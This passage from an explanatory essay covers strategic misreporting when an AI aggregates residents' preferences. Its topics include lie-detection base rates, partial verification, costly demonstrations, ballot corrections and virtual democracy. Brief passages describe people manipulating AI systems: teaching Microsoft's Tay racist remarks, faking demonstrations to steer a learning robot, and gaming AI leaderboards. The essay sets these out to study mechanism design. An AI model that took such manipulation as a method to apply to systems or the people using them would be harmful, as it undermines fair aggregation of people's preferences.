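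In the second experiment, a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover recommended a product and earned between $0 and $1,000 for doing so. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with those of an ideal listener who weighs the speaker's goodwill against the speaker's gain. Four large models had correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. Three models trained to reason at length scored lower, between 0.33 and 0.72. On 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the three models tested had correlations below 0.2. A reminder to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised these to at most about 0.31. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

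*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues) tests whether language models can infer motives such as greed or risk-aversion from a person's moves in two games, and use those motives to predict what the person will do next.

None of these studies tests whether a model can recognise strategic reports from people with different world models. Motives would be weaker evidence of strategic reporting in the town than in an advertisement. Ana wants the dam, so she has a reason to understate the levee's value, but a resident who sincerely distrusts levees would also want the dam.

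### How often a flag is right

Even a much better test would mostly flag sincere people if few residents lie. Suppose 5% of reports are strategic, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the sincere ones. In a town of 1,000 residents, the results would be:

| | Strategic | Sincere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

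Only 45 of the 140 flagged reports, or about 32%, are strategic. The test classifies 90% of reports correctly, but labelling every report sincere would be correct 95% of the time. Loconte and colleagues found the same problem in real detectors. They estimated an average accuracy of 83.6% when nine in ten statements belonged to one class, below the 90% from always guessing that class.

With existing methods, a flag would be even weaker evidence of strategic reporting. If a test were right about 74.4% of both lies and truths, about 13% of flagged reports would be strategic. If half the statements in Markowitz and Levine's study were lies, its models flagged roughly 46% of lies and 37% of truths. At those rates, about 6% of flagged reports would be strategic, hardly more than the 5% the town would get by picking residents at random.

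The share of people who misreport depends on the mechanism. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes an experiment by Chen and Sönmez in which participants ranked schools. Under a rule that rewards strategic rankings, fewer than 14% reported truthfully in one treatment. If the other 86% were all strategic, about 98% of the reports flagged by the 90% test would be strategic. Under two strategyproof rules, 72% and 50% reported truthfully, so many participants misreported even though they couldn't gain by it. A test that detected misreports perfectly would still flag these people, who may only have misunderstood the rule.

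The town could give everyone it flags a second test. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 81% of those who failed both would be strategic. But if both tests relied on the same poor model of Ben's ontology, their errors would not be independent, and he would fail the second for the same reason as the first.

Errors like this fall mainly on people whose world models the AI represents badly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents share Ben's view of the river, and 5% of reports are strategic both in his group and among the other residents. Say the test wrongly flags 40% of the sincere residents in Ben's group and under 7% of the other sincere residents. The test still wrongly flags 10% of sincere residents overall, so the town might not notice the difference between the groups.

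| | Flagged and strategic | Flagged but sincere | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's group | 4.5 | 38 | 11% |
| Everyone else | 40.5 | 57 | 42% |

Digital twins make errors of this kind. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. An AI that made predictions this way would assign low probability to unusual residents' ballots, even honest ones.

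The twins also tended to be more rational than the people they represented. In one study, they were more likely to choose online content strategically, to influence later recommendations. An AI that used a twin to judge whether Ana would lie might therefore overestimate how strategic she is.

### When the town can catch only large lies

A test may be unable to detect small exaggerations but still rule out extreme ones. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) introduced the standard model of this, *partial verification*, in which what people can claim depends on what is true of them.

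Suppose the town can catch any score that is more than 2 points from the truth. Ana scores the levee 8, so the lowest score she can report without being caught is 6. The levee's total would then be 22, which still beats the dam's 19. But if Chloe had scored the levee 6 instead of 10, its honest total would be 20. Ana could then report 6 without being caught, and the dam would win 19 to 18.

No other rule avoids this problem if residents may hold any scores. Suppose a small lie never helps the resident who tells it, but Ana can change the winner from the levee to the dam with a large one. We can move from her true scores to her false ones in equal steps, each too small to detect. Suppose the winner switches once along the way. A resident whose true scores were the ones just before the switch would get the levee by reporting them, but could get the dam with a small lie. Since small lies never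 help, she can't prefer the dam. For the same reason, a resident whose true scores were the ones just after the switch can't prefer the levee.

Ana prefers the dam, so the dam's lead over the levee in these scores starts above zero. It must be at zero or below just before the winner changes, and back at zero or above just after. But the steps are equal, so once the lead has fallen, it must keep falling. The large lie therefore can't benefit her either. A longer version of the argument covers cases where the winner changes several times. So any such rule would already be strategyproof without verification, and with three possible winners it would have a dictator.

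*Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) reports that earlier research found partial verification "essentially useless" for designing truthful mechanisms. It concludes that the designer must be able to catch at least some types of lies even when they are tiny. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) sets out the condition that, for every possible lie, either the person doesn't want to tell it or the designer can detect it. Under the town's original rule, with the others' ballots fixed, Ana gets the dam if she reports less than 3 for the levee. The town can therefore ignore a lie that lowers her score from 8 to 4, but it must catch one that lowers it from 3.1 to 2.9.

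Partial verification is more useful if the town doesn't insist on a mechanism that makes honesty best. Normally, any result that a mechanism can achieve when people lie can also be achieved by one that makes honesty best, which economists call the *revelation principle*. Green and Laffont worked out the condition under which this still holds with partial verification. If someone whose true score is A can claim B, and someone whose true score is B can claim C, then the first person must also be able to claim C. A limit of 2 points breaks this condition, because someone whose true score is 8 can claim 6 but not 4, while someone whose true score is 6 can claim 4.

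Suppose the town wants to build the dam only if Ana's true score for the levee is below 3, and Ana always prefers the dam. No rule can achieve this while giving her a reason to be honest, because with a true score of 3.1 she could claim 2.9. But the town can allow for her lies by building the dam only if she reports less than 1. If her true score is 2.9, she can report 0.9 and get the dam. If it is 3.1, the lowest she can report is 1.1, so the town builds the levee, as it should. But if her true score were 2 and she reported it honestly, the town would wrongly build the levee.

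The test could also catch larger lies more often than smaller ones. In an example from *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018), a GPS logger checks where people say they are, and the chance of catching a lie depends on how far it is from the truth. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* notes that, with payments, this kind of checking makes almost any decision rule possible if even the tiniest lie carries some risk and the penalty is large enough. Suppose a small lie would gain Ana 2 points, but the town has a 1% chance of catching it, in which case the levee wins. The penalty would have to be worth more than 198 points to her. If the test also flagged some honest people, they would have to pay the penalty too.

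### Demonstrations that are costly to fake

An AI can also learn what people value from what they do, but people can act strategically too. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people and doesn't know at first what each of them values. Each person demonstrates a way of doing a task, and the robot then tries to maximize their total reward.

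A demonstration is a move in a game form, so Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies when people care only about what the robot does afterwards. Then only a mixture of unilateral and duple rules can give everyone a demonstration that is best no matter what the others do.

Fickinger and colleagues also show how to manipulate a standard learning method. The method describes behaviour by its features, such as the time someone spends on each kind of square in a grid. It looks for a reward that makes the robot's expected features match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose one of two people spends none of her 40 steps on blue squares, and the other wants the robot to spend 20 there. He can get this by spending all 40 of his own steps there. Ana exaggerated in the same way when she reported 0.4 to bring an average down to 0.6. A computer can find the best false demonstration quickly even in large problems,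 so the difficulty of the calculation won't prevent manipulation.

An earlier version of the paper, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), describes an experiment with simulated people on a 5-by-6 grid whose squares have three features. Each demonstration lasts 40 steps. The second person values the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. He does best with an honest demonstration if the first person cares only about the first feature. But if the first person cares only about the third, he does better by taking a different route from the one he would choose for himself, which leads the robot to infer a different reward and change its route too.

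The proposed remedy is to collect demonstrations that have consequences for the people who give them. Each person then chooses a demonstration to maximise

β × (reward from the demonstration itself) + (expected reward from what the robot does)

The weight β sets how much the demonstration's own consequences matter compared with the robot's later behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β > M, then under any mechanism everyone has a best demonstration that doesn't depend on what the others do. This is easiest to see when there is only one action to choose. A person who demonstrates anything but a favourite loses at least 1 point, which is weighted by β, and can gain at most M from the robot's choice.

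If rewards can be fractions, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's highest reward and their next lower one. In the town, M is 10 and γ is 1, because Chloe scores the levee 10 and the dam 9, so β would have to be above 10. If she scored the dam 9.9, β would have to be above 100. In the grid experiment, the second person had a reason to be honest once β was above 100, and the total reward rose significantly.

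A smaller β can still prevent many lies. Suppose a town has three neighbours, of which one has built a dam, one has built a levee and one has relocated. Each resident votes for an action by living for a while in the neighbouring town that chose it. The action with the most votes wins, and the residents' own town draws lots if there is a tie. If everyone votes honestly, there is a three-way tie, but any one resident could make their second choice win by voting for it instead.

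| | Gain in the decision from voting for second choice | Cost of living there | Voting for second choice pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2β | β < 1 |
| Ben | 0.67 | 4β | β < 0.17 |
| Chloe | 2.67 | β | β < 2.67 |

With β = 1, only Chloe still gains by lying.

Fickinger and colleagues calculate how common such cases are under this voting rule, with three voters and three options. They rescale each voter's values to add up to 1, so a three-way tie is worth 1/3. If β = 0, a voter can have a reason to lie when their second choice is worth more than 1/3 to them, which is true of 1/3 of all possible sets of values. If β = 1, twice the second choice's value must exceed the first choice's value plus 1/3, which is true of 1/9. The same calculation gives 1/(3 + 6β) for any β. These are shares of all possible sets of values, so they don't show how many real voters would lie.

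In the earlier version of the paper, people demonstrate an action in each of many rounds before the robot makes one final choice. With Ana's scores and more than 50 rounds, any plan in which she picks her favourite less than 90% of the time is worse for her than an honest plan.

But if everyone demonstrates only a favourite, the robot can miss a good compromise, as random dictatorship can. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that works with one person at a time and carries out each action that person chooses only the first time they choose it. Impatient people start with their favourite and work down their list, which reveals their whole ranking. With m options, the best possible total is then at most on the order of √(m log m) times the robot's expected total.

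One advantage of this remedy for people with private ontologies is that nobody has to convert their losses into euros or know what they think those losses consist of. If Ben lives behind a levee, he suffers the loss as measured in his own world model. But the stay has to matter to him in the same way as the decision. If he cares only about the town's own river, he loses nothing by living beside another one and can vote as strategically as before.

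Consequences that other people impose can deter sincere reports as well as strategic ones. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks within a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had worse consequences for them. But people also hide sincere opinions at work. If Ben's employer would laugh at him for saying that a river can suffer, he might claim to care only about flood loads. The AI would then learn a false world model from him, even though he wasn't trying to change the town's decision.

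## Correcting for strategic reports and how people respond

An AI could adjust the ballots so that lies do less harm, instead of trying to prove that someone lied. But residents who know about the adjustment can take it into account when choosing what to report.

### Two corrections to Ana's ballot

Suppose Ana has again reported 0 for the levee, so the dam leads the levee 19 to 16, with relocation at 10. The AI might assume that everyone exaggerates and pull every score halfway to 5, which turns a 10 into 7.5 and a 0 into 2.5. The totals become 17 for the dam, 15.5 for the levee and 12.5 for relocation, so the dam still wins. This correction can never change the winner, because it halves every total and adds the same 7.5 to each.

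The AI could instead replace only a suspicious score, such as Ana's 0 for the levee, with a 5. The levee's total rises to 21, and it wins. But if Ana knows that a 2 won't look suspicious, she reports 2, and the dam wins 19 to 18.

The same correction gives some sincere people a reason to lie. Suppose the engineer who distrusts levees takes Ana's place and honestly scores the dam 10, the levee 0 and relocation 5. The dam would win without the correction, but with it she gets the levee, her worst option, unless she reports a 2 that she doesn't believe.

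The AI could treat every levee score of 3 or less as suspicious. Ana then couldn't get the dam, because any score low enough to help her would become a 5. But if Chloe had scored the levee 8 instead of 10, Ana could report 4 without raising suspicion, and the dam would win 19 to 18. A higher threshold would catch that lie too, but it would also change more sincere ballots.

### Why a corrected rule is still a mechanism

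A cleverer AI might find better corrections, but there is a general argument that none of them can make honesty always the best choice:

1. The correction depends only on what people report and on things fixed beforehand, such as the AI's training.
2. The town turns the corrected scores into a decision by a fixed rule, without chance.
3. The same reports therefore always lead to the same action, so the correction and the rule together form a single mechanism.
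4. Each of at least three actions can win.
5. Residents may hold any ranking of the actions, and they care only about which one wins.
6. By Gibbard's theorem, the mechanism either has a dictator or sometimes gives someone a reason to lie.

Gibbard proved the theorem for every game form, so it applies whether the correction is a line of arithmetic or a large neural network. Interviewing Ana doesn't help either, because her answers are also reports, and she can choose them to influence the decision.

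If the AI used chance to choose, the second premise would fail, but Gibbard's results on lotteries would apply. If it fined people, the fifth premise would fail, and the town would need to know how much a fine matters to each resident. Keeping the correction secret would only make it harder for people to find lies that benefit them, and wouldn't affect any of the premises.

The argument also doesn't rule out that a correction could make profitable lies rarer or less harmful, as the threshold of 3 did with the original ballots. Whether it does depends on which scores people hold. The first premise is the easiest to avoid, because an AI might have evidence that doesn't come from reports.

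### An AI that chooses everyone's ballot

The AI could also accept that people vote strategically and do it for them. Residents would tell it their true scores, and it would work out each resident's best ballot. Cranor's *Declared-Strategy Voting* (1996) proposed a system of this kind so that people could state sincere preferences without making their votes less effective.

The idea resembles the proof of the revelation principle, which says that honest reports can reproduce any result people reach in equilibrium by lying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Gibbard with the first version, which covers mechanisms where everyone has a dominant move. The clerk who submitted residents' dominant scores for them is an example of this version. Several economists later extended the principle to people who are uncertain about one another.

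*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives a short proof of the revelation principle. A mediator asks everyone for their private information, computes the lies they would have told in the original equilibrium, and applies the original rule to those lies. If someone could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by telling a different lie under the original rule, so the original lies wouldn't have been an equilibrium.

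The principle makes reports honest, but it doesn't improve the decision. If people's lies would have led to a bad result, the mediator reproduces that result. The principle also doesn't guarantee that honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others do.

In Myerson's proof, each person has a fixed plan that lists what they would report for any preferences they might have. The mediator uses Ana's report only to pick an entry from her own plan, so her report doesn't change what the mediator submits for Ben. An AI that hears everyone's scores and then works out their best ballots would also use Ana's report to choose Ben's ballot, so she may gain by lying to it.

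Suppose the engineer has taken Ana's place again:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Dam | Relocation | Levee |
| Ben | Relocation | Levee | Dam |
| Chloe | Levee | Dam | Relocation |

Suppose also that whenever two residents rank the same action first, the AI makes sure that action wins. It can do this by having both give the action 10 points and the others 0. The action then gets at least 20 points, and no other can get more than 10. In this table, each resident has a different favourite, so the AI has to choose in some other way. Whatever it picks is someone's last choice, and that person's second choice is another resident's favourite. If it picks the levee, the engineer can claim that relocation is her favourite. Two residents then seem to rank relocation first, so the AI chooses it, and she avoids the levee. Ben could do the same if the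 AI picked the dam, and Chloe could if it picked relocation.

The AI also has to decide which equilibrium to look for. If all three people gave relocation 10 and everything else 0 on their ballots, none of them could change the result alone, so this is an equilibrium even though Ana and Chloe like relocation least. Ballots that all gave 10 to the levee and 0 to everything else would also be an equilibrium, and the same is true for the dam.

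The approach does work in some simpler problems with single-peaked preferences, such as averaging beliefs about where a flood will come from. LeGrand and Cytron's *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity* applies it to critics who rate a film from 0 to 1 and want the average to be close to their honest rating. In one example, the five honest ratings are 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.88, which average 0.716. If all five critics exaggerated, their ratings would settle at 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.7. The system therefore collects the honest ratings and announces 0.7.

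Each resident could also have a separate AI *proxy* that votes for them. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) shows that being honest with your own proxy is best exactly when the proxy is loyal, meaning it does as well for you as it can with the reports it can send. A loyal proxy would tell Ana's lie for her, so the town would still receive false scores. An AI that works for the whole town can't be loyal to Ana in this sense if it also has to choose Ben's response to her lie.

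Users may give dishonest instructions even to a proxy that serves only them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies learning programs that repeatedly play a game for their users, and shows that users generally have a reason to misstate their preferences to their own programs. If Ana gives her program a false instruction, she can change what the other programs do, because they adapt to how hers behaves.

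Describing yourself to an AI can also take a lot of effort. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that the revelation principle can fail when sending all your private information takes too much effort. Ben can write three scores in a few seconds, but he might need weeks to explain how the river feels and what wrongs it, so he may prefer the ballot.

### Deciding from evidence that reports can't change

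Suppose the AI estimated everyone's scores from letters, purchases and other records made before anyone heard of the vote. If it estimated them correctly, the levee would win, and Ana's 0 would have no effect. The incentive to misreport that Gibbard's theorem describes would disappear, because reports couldn't change the outcome once the evidence was fixed.

This also means that residents can't correct the AI's mistakes. The levee leads the dam by 5 points, so errors that shift the gap by more than 5 points in the dam's favor would change the decision. If Ben could object that the AI had misunderstood him, his objection would also be a report, and he could make it strategically.

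Choices are often good evidence of what people want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares an AI agent that learns from people's choices with one that relies on preferences they state in a prompt. The agent that learned from choices did at least as well for about three-quarters of the participants, while the rest did better by stating their preferences. Most participants (82%) delegated to the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. A town that relied on choices alone would therefore represent some residents worse, and it couldn't rely on residents to know whether stating their preferences would serve them better.

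People who know that the AI will use their conduct as evidence in later decisions can change how they act to influence those decisions. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the under-employed. Such conduct is a move in a game form, just as a demonstration is.

Araldo and colleagues model a government that pays people to travel by public transport and pays more to those who seem to need more persuasion. The government infers each traveller's type from their past choices. A woman who likes the bus can pretend to prefer her car, but she has to keep driving to be believed, and on those days she gives up both the bus and the subsidy. Earlier models overlooked this loss because they let people declare a false type. The paper derives an upper limit on what a traveller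 can gain by pretending. The limit is lower when types are harder to tell apart, so a less accurate classifier can sometimes discourage manipulation.

That result is about small, repeated choices, and travellers in the model commit to one false type. In the town, Ana only has to pretend until the decision is made, and the decision may last for a century. She gains 2 points if the dam replaces the levee, so she would act as if she distrusted levees whenever doing so lost her less than 2 points.

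### Changing what one wants

If an AI could read everyone's true scores, it would be pointless to lie about them or act in ways meant to disguise them. But the AI researcher Abram Demski has pointed out that people who can't misreport their preferences have a reason to change them instead. Under a rule that rescales everyone's scores to the same range, they would do best to acquire the extreme preferences they would otherwise have faked. Demski suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be real examples of this.

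If Ana came to value a standing levee at only 2, her true score for the levee would be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the dam would win. By her current scores, she would get 10 instead of 8. Lie detection would not catch this, because every report would be true.

Gibbard's theorem applies to this too. If people could adopt any preferences they liked, adopting them would be a move in a game form. With three possible actions and no dictator, their original preferences would sometimes give them a reason to change. In practice, people can't change what they want at will, and a change may leave them worse off in other decisions. Ana, for example, might stop enjoying her walks along the old levee. But she can choose what she reads and whom she listens to, and a political movement can try to harden the views of thousands of people.

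### Consent to being read

Residents may also object to the AI's use of their records. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers AI agents that infer their users' wealth from personal data and recommend more expensive products to richer users. It argues that such inferences violate the norms under which people shared the data. The town's AI would have a better purpose, but it could still violate those norms. Ana gave her bank the details of her house to get a loan, and Ben may have told a friend about the river in confidence.

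Asking for consent makes the evidence depend on people's choices again. Ana could release only the letters in which she complains about levees. If the AI treated missing letters as a sign that she had something to hide, residents who value their privacy would lose influence or feel forced to release their letters. The town could seek general consent long before any particular decision, when nobody knows which records will help them. But people would then be agreeing to uses they can't foresee.

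### Could such an AI skip voting theory?

Some people think that a superintelligent AI able to see what everyone believes and wants wouldn't need most of voting theory. Readers debated this view in the comments on Akshat Mahajan's 2020 LessWrong post, *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*. The reader who defended the view argued that the AI should combine people's evidence instead of their opinions, and then maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

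The case for combining evidence is strong when people share a model. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and both coins land heads. Each sees only their own result, so each gives a 0.5 chance that both are heads. Averaging their opinions gives 0.5, but anyone who knew both results would be certain.

One reply was that combining people's evidence requires them to consider the same hypotheses and agree on what each observation means. Two people tossing coins meet these conditions, but Ana and Ben don't. Ben may count an unusual silence on the water as evidence that the river is distressed, while Ana's model doesn't include that possibility. To combine their evidence within its own model, the AI would first have to decide whether rivers can be distressed. The town avoided that decision by letting each resident score the actions privately.

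Another reply was that someone still has to choose the weights. The defender accepted that choices alone can't determine the weights, but suggested that an AI might find them by measuring how much enjoyment people feel. This wouldn't help with Ben, because his scores measure wrongs to the river rather than enjoyment.

A third reply was that voting also depends on people seeing the process as legitimate and taking part in good faith. Residents who have only been observed may not accept the result as theirs. So even if such an AI removed the need to catch liars, the town would still have to agree on how to combine its observations.

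### Models that vote for people

Existing proposals are more modest. They learn a model of each person from a limited number of answers and use the models in many later decisions. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, distinguish three ways to turn answers into decisions. A strategic report enters each at a different point:

| Method | How it works | Where a strategic report enters |
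|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | Fits one model to everyone's answers | Each false answer shifts the shared model directly |
| Virtual democracy | Learns a model of each person, and the models vote on each case | False answers train a model that then votes for false preferences |
| Combined models | Learns a model of each person and merges them into one | False answers change one person's weights, and so the merged weights |

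In a virtual democracy, the models don't vote strategically, but people can still distort the votes by misreporting their preferences. If the system learns from Ana's false reports that she hates levees, her model will vote against them for years, including levees she wants. This may deter her from lying, but she can still gain if the lie helps her more often than it hurts.

The system's designers may be unable to tell that something is wrong. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million participants in the Moral Machine. It notes that nobody knows what those participants would have chosen together in a new case, so the system can't be tested against a correct answer. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) adds that 13 comparisons per person are too few for accurate individual models,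 so it models whole countries instead. This reduces the influence of any one person, whether they are lying or sincerely hold an unusual view.

People can also influence the result without giving false answers. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) examines websites that rank AI models by asking visitors which of two responses they prefer. Visitors can promote a model by submitting more prompts of the kind it handles well and then voting honestly. In the town, Ana could similarly keep asking the AI to consider cases where levees fail. The paper suggests looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, but this can miss people who distort only some of their votes or share the work among a group.

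Baharav and colleagues study the third method and assume that the system knows each person's true weights. They want the merged model to be *proportional*, meaning that a group making up a share α of the population agrees with at least a share α of the merged model's pairwise rankings. Feffer and colleagues found that the usual average isn't proportional even if everyone is honest.

Baharav and colleagues propose the *angular mean* instead. It represents each person's weights as an arrow and picks the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to the arrows, weighted by group size. They prove that this is always proportional in the long run if the items to be ranked are spread evenly in all directions. If two groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart and the minority makes up 30% of people, the angular mean lies 0.3 × 150 = 45 degrees from the majority's arrow. The minority then wins 45/150,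 or 30%, of the disputed cases, compared with about 12.5% under the usual average.

In the three real datasets the researchers tested, people's weights were so similar that the angular mean and the average worked about equally well. When the researchers kept only the two features on which people differed most, the worst-off voter in a dataset about who should receive a kidney got 3.3 times their proportional share of agreement under the angular mean and only 0.3 times under the average. Each of the 404 voters counted as a separate group, so a proportional share was only about 0.25% of the rankings.

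The angular mean doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the arrows are at right angles, the minority is honest, and the majority tilts its reported arrow about 39 degrees away from the minority's. The two reports are then about 129 degrees apart. The mean lies 30% of the way from the majority's report to the minority's, which is about 39 degrees, so it lands exactly on the majority's true arrow. The minority then wins no disputed cases. Proportional treatment therefore depends on people answering honestly when the system learns their weights.

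### Settling for less than strategyproofness

The town could accept a rule under which lying sometimes helps but usually isn't worth the trouble. For example, the rule could keep the gain from lying small, as the approximate guarantee for labellers does. Roberson (2026), in *Interacting Principal-Agent Games*, considers several organisations whose incentive schemes affect one another. An equilibrium between them may not exist if every scheme must make honesty exactly optimal. Under broad conditions, one does exist if the schemes allow people an average expected gain from lying of up to ε, for any positive ε.

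The average gain from lying can be small even when a few people gain a lot. If lying gained 1% of residents 5 points each and the rest nothing, the average gain would be only 0.05. In the town, the gains aren't small even for Ana. With the others' ballots fixed, someone who scores the dam 10, the levee 3.1 and relocation 0 could gain 6.9 points by lying. In a town of thousands, one ballot rarely changes the outcome, so the expected gain is tiny. But exaggerating takes almost no effort, and the result may change if thousands of people do it. To get honest ballots, the town would need residents who dislike lying more than they value the small gain, and who don't coordinate.

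Another aim is to make honesty best on average, given what people believe about one another. Myerson describes a mediator who helps a seller and a buyer trade. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, and all combinations are equally likely. If the mediator recommends a price halfway between their reported values whenever both can gain, a seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming to value it at $80.

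To make honesty an equilibrium while treating the buyer and seller alike, the mediator has to block some trades that would benefit both. The best such plan blocks a sixth of the trades between an eager trader (a $0 seller or a $100 buyer) and a reluctant one, so overall the two miss a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. Each must also report without knowing the other's report, because a $0 seller who knew that the buyer had reported $100 would expect about $67 from lying and $50 from honesty.

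For this to work in the town, the AI would have to know what each resident expects the others to report and keep the ballots secret. Both are difficult, because residents with different ontologies may have very different expectations, and Ana already knows how her neighbours will vote.

The town could also choose a rule under which useful lies exist but are hard to find. *Computer Science and Game Theory* notes that, for some voting rules with three or more candidates, finding a useful lie can be computationally hard. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained over 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods in elections with 5 to 21 voters. The networks had only limited information about the other votes. They learned to exploit the Borda count, which gives options points according to their rank on each ballot.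 They had much less success with instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, although a manipulator with full information could gain considerably there.

The difficulty of finding a profitable lie offers little protection when there are only three actions. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, Ana has only 1,331 possible ballots, and a computer given the others' votes can quickly try them all. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of exhaustive search to find every profitable lie in small elections, in order to test whether language models find them too.

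If an AI corrects the ballots, Ana also has to predict how it will respond to each of them. She could do this by experimenting with a copy of the AI. The town could keep the AI secret to prevent this, but then residents who suspect that it misreads their honest ballots couldn't test it either.
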